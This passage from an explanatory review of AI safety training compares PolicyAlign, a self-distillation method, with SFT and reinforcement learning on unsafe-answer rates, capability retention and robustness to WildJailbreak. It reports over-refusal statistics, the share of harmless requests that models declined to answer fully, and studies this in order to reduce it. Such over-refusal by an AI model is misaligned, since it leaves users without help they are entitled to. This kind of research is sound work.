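where $y_{<t}$ stands for the words the student has written so far. This divergence is large when the student considers a word likely and the teacher does not. Suppose that only two opening words are possible, and the student gives "Sure" a probability of 50% while the teacher gives it 1%. The divergence is then about 1.6. If training lowers the student's probability to 10%, the divergence falls to about 0.14.

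The student therefore writes its own answers, as in reinforcement learning, and gets a correction for every word, as in SFT. The method needs no human demonstrations, comparisons or reward model.

Wu and colleagues tested it on three chat models. They compared it with leaving the policy in the prompt, with SFT on safe answers that the strong language model had written from the policy, and with reinforcement learning using a reward model that was given the policy. Each cell gives the average share of harmful requests answered unsafely on four test sets, then the share of harmless but alarming requests that the model did not fully answer.

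| | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 19.3% / 8.0% | 31.5% / 5.6% | 23.9% / 3.6% |
| Policy in the prompt | 8.2% / 31.2% | 19.3% / 14.8% | 7.5% / 17.6% |
| SFT | 5.6% / 26.8% | 8.0% / 18.4% | 3.7% / 20.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 5.6% / 20.6% | 7.5% / 18.0% | 3.5% / 13.8% |
| PolicyAlign | 4.7% / 10.0% | 7.0% / 11.2% | 3.0% / 9.6% |

PolicyAlign had the lowest rate of unsafe answers in all three models, but its advantage was larger in over-refusal. It also did little harm to other abilities. On a set of maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.4% before training, 40.4% after SFT and 54.2% after PolicyAlign. In tests on finance, the model answered 99.9% of safe requests before training, 85.6% after SFT and 99.3% after PolicyAlign.

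The student ended up safer and less prone to over-refusal than a model with the policy in its prompt. One likely reason is that Wu and colleagues trained only on harmful requests, so the student was never trained on the teacher's needless refusals of harmless ones. The teacher also improved during training, because the researchers kept updating it towards the student.

The comparison with SFT changes both the source of the training text and the use of corrections. The SFT answers came from another, stronger model, while PolicyAlign used text and corrections from copies of the model itself. The comparison doesn't include SFT on answers that the same model wrote while it could see the policy, which would have shown how much the corrections add.

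PolicyAlign also depends on choosing the right requests to train on. Wu and colleagues measured how much more probability the student assigned to its own answer than to the teacher's, averaged over the words, and trained on the requests with the largest gaps. With randomly chosen requests, Qwen2.5-7B answered about 26% of the disguised requests from WildJailbreak unsafely, compared with 12% for the full method and 14% for SFT. The safety advantage over SFT therefore seems to come at least as much from the selection of requests as from the corrections. Wu and colleagues tested only single text messages and a policy clear enough for the teacher to apply, so long conversations and ambiguous rules remain open problems.

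### What is left of the claim about demonstrations

The table for PolicyAlign includes one of the fairest comparisons of SFT with reinforcement learning, because both methods used the same written policy. In all three models, SFT achieved at least 97% of the reduction in unsafe answers that reinforcement learning achieved. This was also true for disguised requests. On WildJailbreak, the unsafe rate for the Llama model was 9.5% after SFT and 12.3% after reinforcement learning. The corresponding rates were 13.7% and 13.2% for the smaller Qwen model, and 4.6% and 5.0% for the larger one. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, plain SFT achieved at most half of the improvement on disguised requests that training on comparisons did. The models and feedback methods differ between the two studies, but the contrast suggests that some of the weakness attributed to SFT comes from the particular demonstrations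 used.

Supervised demonstrations can therefore teach a policy that carries over to requests and settings outside the examples, if the training includes good reasons, documents about the policy, or answers written with the policy in view. The most striking evidence that reasons help comes from agents' choices, and the evidence on refusals is more mixed. In the STAR-1 experiment, reasons helped reasoning models but not ordinary chat models.

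The quality of many of these demonstrations also depends on feedback. GPT-4o rejected about 94% of the candidate examples for STAR-1, and OpenAI filtered its demonstrations with the reward model that it later used for reinforcement learning. Having Claude rewrite its own advice accounted for the difference between 19% and 1%. These methods use feedback to build the dataset before training starts, so their success doesn't show that a developer doesn't need feedback.

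Reinforcement learning after SFT still has practical advantages. In the PolicyAlign comparison, it preserved general abilities much better than SFT alone. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.8% on three tests before training, 38.0% after SFT and 43.6% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also caused less over-refusal in all three models, though only slightly less in one. It can also help correct failures that remain after training on demonstrations. The models that Pathmanathan and Huang studied answered many requests safely most of the time but not always, so sampling several answers to one of these requests gives a judge both good and bad ones to tell apart.

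Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve skills such as coding, so the effects of safety training have to last through it. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with versions of a small Claude model, some of which they had first trained on high-quality demonstrations and documents about the constitution. These versions stayed ahead of one without that preparation throughout reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks. The researchers used SFT for most of their experiments because it let them try many datasets quickly, but they report similar effects from using the same prompts in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards.
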